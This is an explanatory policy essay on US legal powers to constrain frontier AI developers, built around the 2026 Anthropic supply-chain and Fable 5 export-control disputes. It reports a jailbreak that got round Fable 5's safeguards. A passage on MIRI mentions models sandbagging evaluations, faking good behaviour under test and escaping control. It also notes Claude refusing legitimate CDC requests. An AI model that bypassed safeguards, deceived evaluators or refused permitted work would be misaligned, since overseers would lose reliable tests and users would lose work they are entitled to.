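# Whether a Government Can Shut Down or Constrain a Frontier AI Developer on National-Security Grounds

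## Ways a government can constrain an AI company, and where its powers come from

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are leading American examples. Governments buy these models but also fear them, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. In the United States, officials who want to restrict such a company on national-security grounds mostly have to use laws that Congress passed before anyone sold access to a large language model, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

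In February 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a supplier that could sabotage or subvert government systems, and shut it out of military supply chains. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, and the government's appeal in one case was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary of that case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

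The other dispute began on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the requirement on June 30.

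### From declining to buy to closing the company

A developer trains a model on large banks of chips and keeps the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer runs it on servers and sells access over the internet, so customers can use the model without receiving the weights. A government can interfere with any of these steps. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that US officials would impose one restriction after another as their security worries grew, and would nationalize developers outright only as a last resort. The measures differ mainly in how much a developer could still do once they were in place.

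The mildest constraint is declining to buy from the company, which any customer can do. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. A government that withdraws from such an agreement takes away that income but leaves the rest of the company's business alone. Anthropic does not dispute this power. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

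Excluding a company from contracts reaches further, because it binds other buyers too. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the head of an agency can bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. An aircraft maker would then have to stop using Claude to write code for a military project, but could still use it for its airliners. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's February directive went further, forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even under the directive, Anthropic could keep training models and selling them to everyone else.

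Informal pressure is harder to place on the scale. An official asks for a change and leaves the company to infer the consequences of refusing. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the Commerce Department sent its letter only after the company refused. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites reports that several other developers now let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. A company that gives way may delay a release, turn away buyers or tighten its safeguards, which can cost it more than losing a contract. Because the company takes these steps itself, there may be no formal order for a judge to review.

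Governments usually limit who may use a model through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US system under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under those regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight, through a private "is informed" letter and without public rulemaking. It has done so fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls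 Directive"* (2026).

For a developer, a limit on foreign users means lost customers abroad and a new duty to find out who everyone is. It can also lock engineers out of their own work. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), pointed out that even a control on the weights alone, which would not touch ordinary users, would cut off employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including the researchers best placed to fix whatever had worried the government. (Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain litigation.)

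An order to take a model offline stops its sale to everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order had this effect even though Commerce aimed it only at foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The developer keeps its weights, chips and other products, and it can bring the model back quickly, as Anthropic did the day after the controls ended. In the meantime, it earns nothing from the model, and customers lose whatever they built on it.

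A government may compel work when it wants a model that the company will not supply on the terms offered. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth warned Anthropic's representatives that the Department might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its two restrictions. The work needed to remove a restriction depends on whether it is a contract term or part of the model's trained behaviour. The limits on military use were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so dropping them would have required little more than signing a new agreement. Other limits, such as Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons, are trained into the model. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the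 federal public-health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to open up suitable access. To force a change in trained behaviour, a government would have to order engineers to build something they might believe to be unsafe.

When a government takes control of an AI company, the business keeps running under new management. Officials, or executives who answer to them, would have the model weights and would decide what the company trained next, who could use it and which safeguards stayed in place. They would also depend on researchers, who could resign.

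Closing the company would end its training, research and sales at once. Neither of the 2026 disputes came close to this. Even after a closure, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could still run the model, unless someone had deleted the weights.

### The president, Congress and the steel mills

An American official who gives any of these orders needs authority from either the Constitution or a statute, which is a law passed by Congress. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president and makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. A statute may give a power to the president or to a department. The leading case on how these two sources of authority relate concerned the steel industry.

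In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies disagreed over a new contract. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, under his regulations. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

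On June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes let the government take property, but the administration conceded that it had not met their conditions. It had complained that the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected an amendment allowing seizures in labour emergencies. Black also held that Truman's command of the armed forces did not give him the power, because taking private property to keep production going through a labour dispute was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military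 authorities".

Judges and lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Its author, Robert Jackson, had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and knew from the inside how presidents get legal advice in a crisis. Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and described three situations, in a grouping he himself called "somewhat over-simplified":

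1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on independent constitutional powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which the two branches may share authority. The outcome here is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
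3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", since the president has only those constitutional powers that remain after subtracting whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest. The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure, and Truman had used none of the procedures Congress had provided for seizing a plant that defied compulsory government orders, for condemning property under eminent domain (the power to take property for public use), or for protecting the wider economy during a labour dispute.

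Jackson also explained why he would not make an exception for emergencies. He suspected that the framers had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he pointed to Germany, where the Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. German governments used this power more than 250 times in thirteen years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. Britain had fought two world wars under sweeping emergency powers that Parliament granted and could take back. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

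An official who restricts an AI company will therefore try to point to a statute, and the argument will often be about whether its words cover what the official did. The words rarely settle everything, since Congress also leaves officials some room to decide when and how to act, known as executive discretion. Under the supply-chain law, for example, an agency head who wants to exclude a supplier must determine in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The supplier must get notice and a chance to respond, although the agency head may postpone both when an urgent security interest requires it. The agency head initially decides what counts as necessary, reasonable or urgent.

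Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also raised concerns about the Commerce Department's discretion six days after the June order. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which provisions the Department was relying on and what evidence it had. They also asked whether it had assessed other companies' models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the requirement, and who would decide. A department can have a sound statutory basis for requiring a licence without having a public answer to most of these questions.

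Officials can do a good deal under existing law. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the Defense Production Act and the export regulations among the most promising tools for overseeing frontier models without new legislation. It also concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly need a new statute. A law may support one order against one company and still be a poor foundation for a permanent regime, so both judgements can be right.

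### How a company challenges an order

A company that thinks an order is unlawful can ask a federal court to set it aside, usually on some mix of four grounds. It can argue that the official exceeded the powers granted by the statute. For example, Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on or disrupt the systems that use it, and a company may argue that nothing it has done fits that definition. It can argue that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the official's reasons are incoherent or unsupported by the evidence. A judge applying this test examines the reasoning, not whether another choice would have been wiser. If the company had no proper notice or chance to answer, it can claim a denial of due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. It can also claim that the government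 violated the First Amendment by punishing it for what it said. Anthropic raised all four grounds against its designation as a supply-chain risk. Lin accepted them in August, but the D.C. Circuit, ruling under a different supply-chain statute, rejected them in September. The outcome of such cases depends heavily on deference, the weight a court gives to an official's judgement instead of deciding the matter afresh.

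A full case takes months, so companies often ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce a measure until the judge has decided the case. Lin issued one on March 26. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the government from enforcing the president's ban or Hegseth's designation and returned the parties to their positions before those actions. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other AI providers.

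An injunction may also come too late. Lin ruled quickly, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, but she delayed her injunction by seven days, which gave the government time to appeal. In 1952 an appeals court suspended the steel injunction on the day the trial judge issued it. If Anthropic had gone to court on June 12 and won an injunction as quickly, the ruling would have come on June 29. With the same seven-day delay, it would have taken effect after the government had lifted the controls.

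People who agree on what the law says still disagree about how a government should use it. Some want officials to act under existing law when a model looks dangerous, and Sacks has defended the June order as a reluctant last resort of that kind. Others, including Rozenshtein, want Congress to first pass a law that grants the power and sets standards and a process for using it. Anthropic says it also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process. A third view is that Congress should not grant a power to shut down AI developers, however carefully it drafts the law.

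## The case for acting now under existing law

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, published the fullest defence of the June order the day after Commerce issued it. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes it at length. His argument starts from how Anthropic had released its two models. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, went only to a limited group. Fable 5, the version on public sale, is the same model with safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets round such safeguards, so anyone with a good enough jailbreak for Fable has, in effect, obtained Mythos.

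According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government (reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing) had found one. Sacks wrote that officials "reluctantly" imposed the control when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not fix it or withdraw the model. He added that they hoped to lift the control as soon as the company repaired the safeguards, and that they were not pursuing the Pentagon's earlier dispute. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

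Sacks presented this second-hand account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call from officials contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. But the case for acting under existing law doesn't depend entirely on which account is right, because it is about who should make the decision if a model may be dangerous and the law doesn't specifically address it.

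### Dangerous models and short deadlines

The argument begins with the capabilities of advanced models. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the subject after banks warned that the models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. In May Bessent told Fox News that there had been "a step change in the power of one large language model", and that other companies would follow. One of the Federal Reserve's systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic if it failed. An attacker who stopped those transfers could do as much economic damage as a military strike, whatever use the developer intended for the model.

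Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took this reasoning furthest in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written during the Pentagon dispute. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If that comparison is right, Thompson argued, the United States has an interest in "what Anthropic is allowed to do period", not only in what it sells to the military. He argued that no state would let a private firm build power rivaling its army's and keep the final say over its use. Thompson accepted that current models are nowhere near that powerful and did not want the government to destroy Anthropic, but he thought the company's own forecasts lead to such a conflict.

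A dangerous capability is a poor reason for stopping one model if others have it too. Anthropic says the jailbreak found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argued that this made the restriction hard to sustain. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, an administration official responded to Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The two sides may be describing different things. Anthropic was talking about the flaws found in one demonstration, while officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked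 Mythos's full cyber abilities. If the workaround did that, it matters little that the demonstration found only minor flaws.

Defenders of the order say there isn't time to wait for Congress. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, which raised the prospect of reverse-engineering or distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for the suspicion, but if it was correct, every day of delay mattered because no later order could retrieve what the group had copied.

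Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counts the speed of the response in its favour. He said in October that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back, and that people could rely on this president "to act with urgency" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Yet the government may have had an earlier chance to act. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, according to the Miami Herald. If so, they could have raised their worries before hundreds of millions of people had access. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, offered a fair reply in Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*. The military knows a fighter jet's range and weapons years before anyone decides who may buy it, but even a thousand testers cannot try everything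 the public will try with a model. That is a good reason to have some power to act after release, but it doesn't show that officials needed to use it the same afternoon. Schneider's guest Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours strong export controls, did not know whether this jailbreak needed a fix within half a day or left time for more discussion.

### Secret evidence and broad laws

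A developer knows its model better than any official does, but it may not know what a foreign intelligence service is doing with it. This is the main reason to let officials act on information they cannot publish. Before the June order, the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient, according to Digital Today. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department staff who assess models work outside BIS.

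Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company cannot repair a fault that officials will not describe, and as Just Security observed, one-off private directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. In June, the first warning came from a private company, Amazon, which Trump called "a competitor and a part owner" of Anthropic. Amazon's researchers may have been entirely right, but their findings were not intelligence that only a state can gather. Defenders can answer that officials can show evidence to a company without publishing it, and Anthropic did send technical staff to Washington that weekend. But the meeting came after the order, which weakens that answer.

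Legislators cannot describe a danger that nobody has met yet, so they have often written emergency and export laws broadly and left officials to apply them. The June letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Michael has pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption. Asked about the Defense Production Act, Trump told Axios (2026), "I have the power to use a lot of things", and added that he might not need to.

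Some opponents of the administration's actions concede part of this argument. Rozenshtein thought the June order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. Hwang and Roland (2026) supported Anthropic in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* but accepted that Congress had given the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks". Under Justice Jackson's scheme, a president's power is greatest when such a statute actually authorizes his action.

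Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes that using a model online counts as an export. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises a practical doubt, pointing out that inspectors can trace physical goods by serial number and visit the warehouse, whereas a model sold over the internet has only user accounts. The June order took effect anyway because the developer controls its own servers.

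Lawmakers objected more to the method than to the wording. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily show new models to the government. On this view, some vagueness is useful because a company unsure where the line is has a reason to talk to officials first. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

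### Who answers for national security

The last step is about accountability, and Joel Thayer has argued it most fully. He is an attorney and senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, where the docket lists at least a dozen supporting Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which concerns the Pentagon dispute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The reason is partly operational. Commanders who plan around a model need to know that it will be available, and AFPI's brief argued that a supplier who can withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

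Vague limits make this worse because somebody has to interpret them. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, worried that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company more authority over the Pentagon than it appeared to be asking for, and that it might press other military contractors in the same way. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, wants elected leaders to answer questions such as what counts as autonomous, and whether a weapon is defensive if it protects a ship during an attack on someone else. Leigh Ann O'Neill, AFPI's chief legal officer, said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure". The Nation (2026) quoted Michael as saying, "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties."

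But "veto" overstates the power Anthropic had. It could refuse to sell on certain terms, and the Pentagon could then buy from someone else. Thayer expected this, and recalled that when Google pulled out of Project Maven, a drone-surveillance programme, Palantir took its place. A supplier that the military can replace so easily does not control the terms of war. The veto argument is much stronger for the months before a replacement is ready. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which shows that the Pentagon had no replacement ready. But that requirement also suggests that the Pentagon did not think Claude too dangerous to use in the meantime.

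Everyone in this part of the debate says that Congress should settle the underlying questions. Thayer wants it to take up surveillance, and Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues for new legal restrictions on military uses that the public finds unacceptable and for stronger legal protections around government procurement. They disagree about who should decide until Congress acts. Thayer and Thompson say officials should, because officials answer to an elected president and Amodei was not elected. Anthropic answers that "lawful" covers things Congress never considered. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

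Thayer's argument is also narrower than Sacks's. It explains why the Pentagon might drop a supplier that insists on conditions, but not why the government should stop a hospital from using the same supplier's model. To justify that, the government needs the argument about dangerous capabilities.

### Abuse and the checks on it

Officials who can act quickly, on secret evidence and under broad laws, can also punish a company they dislike. Some officials' remarks support this concern. Sacks denied any link between the June order and the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth treated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A few days later, when Axios asked Trump whether the company was a threat to national security, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had come away from a summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". And when an interviewer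 asked Michael in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, which suggests he does not see them as a reluctant last resort.

Defenders of discretion can accept that officials may sometimes use it badly and still point to judicial review after the fact. Thayer agreed with Judge Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Defenders can also point out that the June measure was temporary. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew it after BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion, meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Voters can also remove a government that abuses its powers, but not a company's management.

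These checks are weaker for a short order like the one in June than for a long-running policy. The June order lasted eighteen days, which left a court little time to rule, and it ended then because Commerce chose to end it. Voters can only judge an order they know about, and the public read the letter because Bloomberg published it.

The better defence is that a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a mistaken failure to act. Officials can restore a suspended model in a day, but nobody can undo the theft of a dangerous capability. McGuire cautions that suspensions do lasting harm too. He thinks only three companies are relevant at the frontier, and that investors may stop funding new models if those companies come to expect a drastic order whenever someone finds a flaw. He would accept drastic controls on a company that was "very actively hostile", but wanted the government to work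 with any other.

The argument justifies the June order only if the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get from other models on sale, and the danger was too close to allow a few more days of talks. Anthropic must also have refused a workable fix, rather than just argued about how serious the problem was. Officials must have had evidence that would convince a neutral expert, and a statute that covered what they ordered. Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak gave attackers such an advantage and that it refused a workable fix. The government has not published the evidence that might settle how close the danger was and whether a neutral expert would be convinced.

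Sacks's demand that Anthropic fix the model or withdraw it also assumes that a fix exists. McGuire thinks it probably does, since models have become harder to jailbreak over the past year or two, and he expects that developers can make the risk very low, though never zero. If he is right, a short suspension would give Anthropic time to repair the model. But if determined testers can always find another way around the safeguards, a government that applied Sacks's test consistently would have to make developers withdraw every model as capable as Mythos.

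## The case that Congress must write the power first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, he asked for a law that would allow it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Amodei wanted Congress to follow the Federal Aviation Administration's approach to regulating aircraft safety.

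Under Amodei's plan, developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computation to a qualified outside tester. The tester would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the model posed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" its deployment. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Before this proposal, Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, because he thought the risks were too poorly understood for anything stricter. He says Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, convinced him that the risks were now clear enough to justify stricter rules.

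The law would regulate Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which has promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that already runs such tests can comply more cheaply than a newcomer. But the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would spare most newcomers. It covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

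Anthropic's interest shows more clearly in the limits it suggests on the regulator. In one version, the agency could act only by suing, and only over listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could not rely on its own assessment of the danger. That would protect Anthropic from an official with a grudge, but also stop an official with good secret intelligence from acting until an evaluator agreed. Anthropic offers this as one option among several, and says courts could fast-track cases of imminent danger.

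Some people thought Anthropic had brought the June order on itself. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." But a person can want AI regulated and still object to the order, just as they can want aviation inspectors without wanting a cabinet secretary to ground one airline by private letter.

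Rozenshtein made a similar distinction three days after the order, which he called a "standardless export letter" that worked as a "global kill switch". The order had shown that the government could turn off a frontier model, but lifting it would not settle when the government should do so. If Washington means to keep doing this, he argued, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". His argument holds even if officials were right about Fable 5 and bore Anthropic no ill will.

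### What a written standard would change

The most immediate gain from a statute would be that companies would know what to fix. The government and Anthropic settled the June dispute through private letters. Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that they published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government's concern. Another developer with a similar flaw would have little guidance.

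Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard. Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

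Ball's remedy relies less on government than Amodei's. He would turn the state laws that require developers to publish safety plans into federal law, then have private auditors check that each company follows its plan. The government would license the auditors and could either require certification or reward it with protection from lawsuits or access to federal contracts. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay technical experts more than the government can, buy computing power faster and perhaps win acceptance abroad. He also has an interest in the outcome. *What Should Be Done*, published in full in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, names OpenAI as his future employer.

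He admits that his auditors would at first check companies against rules the companies had written, but argues that nobody else can yet write better ones. His plan includes no separate power to block a single model. If certification were compulsory, though, a company that lost it could be shut out of the field, a harsher penalty than losing one product.

A written standard would also make it easier to see whether officials treat similar cases the same way. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Maldonado would require officials to show, before restricting an American model, that users could not get the same capability from a foreign model or from one whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise the restriction could send customers to models that no American authority can switch off.

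Without such a test, favouritism is hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuse it to the Democrats. The June order actually did begin with a private report from a competitor. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that this is already the kind of industry influence that people fear a regulator would bring. He proposes that an agency validate such reports independently and put its findings in writing.

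Statutes also last longer than executive policies. In January 2025 Trump dropped a Biden-era scheme under which the Commerce Department collected developers' safety-test results. Eighteen months later, his own officials wanted that sort of information. Policy can change even faster under one president. An executive order of June 2 said its section on voluntary testing did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, and ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them.

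Finally, a statute would give judges a definite standard to apply. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model, send it to Congress within 48 hours and let the order lapse after thirty days unless they have new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the June order, which ended after eighteen days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it.

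A statute written for this purpose could also benefit the government. Rasser warns that courts may apply the major questions doctrine to AI, in which case they would look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting so large a claim of executive power. An order issued under such a statute would be much safer from that challenge.

The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute "cannot stop a future administration from acting differently". The old powers would remain, so a president who found the new procedure slow could go back to export controls. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one, or attach the same safeguards to every other route, as the Center for American Progress proposes. A president who ignored such a limit would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

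### A power to halt development

Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems could, "perhaps relatively soon", come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than those in his plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development, wants governments to start building those measures now.

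MIRI wants what it calls an "off switch". According to openparliament.ca, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025 that this meant having the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict the most powerful general systems if governments decided to. He said it did not mean shutting down all AI.

The reason differs from the one behind the June order, when officials feared that an adversary would misuse Fable 5. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives most weight to loss of control. It argues that developers may soon build systems that outperform the best humans at any task, while understanding little about how those systems work and having no robust way to steer them. A system with goals its makers never intended could then cause human extinction even if no one misused it.

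If the danger is that a developer loses control of its model, checking customers' nationality does nothing to prevent it. Blocking a release may also come too late, because a company can lose control of a model that it uses only internally. The government would need power over training itself. Anthropic's framework includes loss of control among its four dangers, but the remedies it lists are fines and limits on deployment and use, which would not stop a training run.

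MIRI also doubts that tests will reliably identify dangerous models. A capable model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation, and some current models have faked good behaviour under test conditions. Amodei's plan depends on an outside tester noticing that a model is dangerous. The power he proposes to block deployment would address much of MIRI's concern if testers can do that reliably and early enough, but otherwise a dangerous model could pass every test.

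A halt in one country would leave the others free to continue, so MIRI ties the power to a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft that would stop dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available. The United States and China would sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Owners of more than sixteen top-end AI chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent; sixteen were worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them to monitored sites. Inspectors would concentrate on chips because a handful of companies design and make most of them, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. Each country would also need a domestic agency to enforce restrictions on research.

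These limits are far stricter than Anthropic's. MIRI's draft would ban training starting at a tenth of the computation that triggers testing under Anthropic's framework. About thirty models had passed Anthropic's threshold by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so under the draft nobody could train another model on GPT-4's scale without a special exemption.

Others want a slowdown instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay in which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they want the United States and China to verify that companies in both countries are moving towards superintelligence slowly and safely. Anthropic has moved somewhat in this direction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes a June post in which the company favoured giving the world the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. MIRI agrees that the option should exist, but would use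 it now.

### Slow legislators and wrong thresholds

Amodei himself argues that Congress is too slow, since AI can go from a toy to a world-changing technology in the years Congress may take to pass a law. The law may also be weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had won little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. A law that only required Anthropic to publish its test results would not have established how to respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak.

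The administration can publish rules without waiting for Congress, as both Maldonado and the Atlantic Council recommend. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the June controls were a step towards objective, government-wide standards (Swift 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But in August the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to make it public. Companies cannot plan around rules they haven't seen, so experience so far favours a statute.

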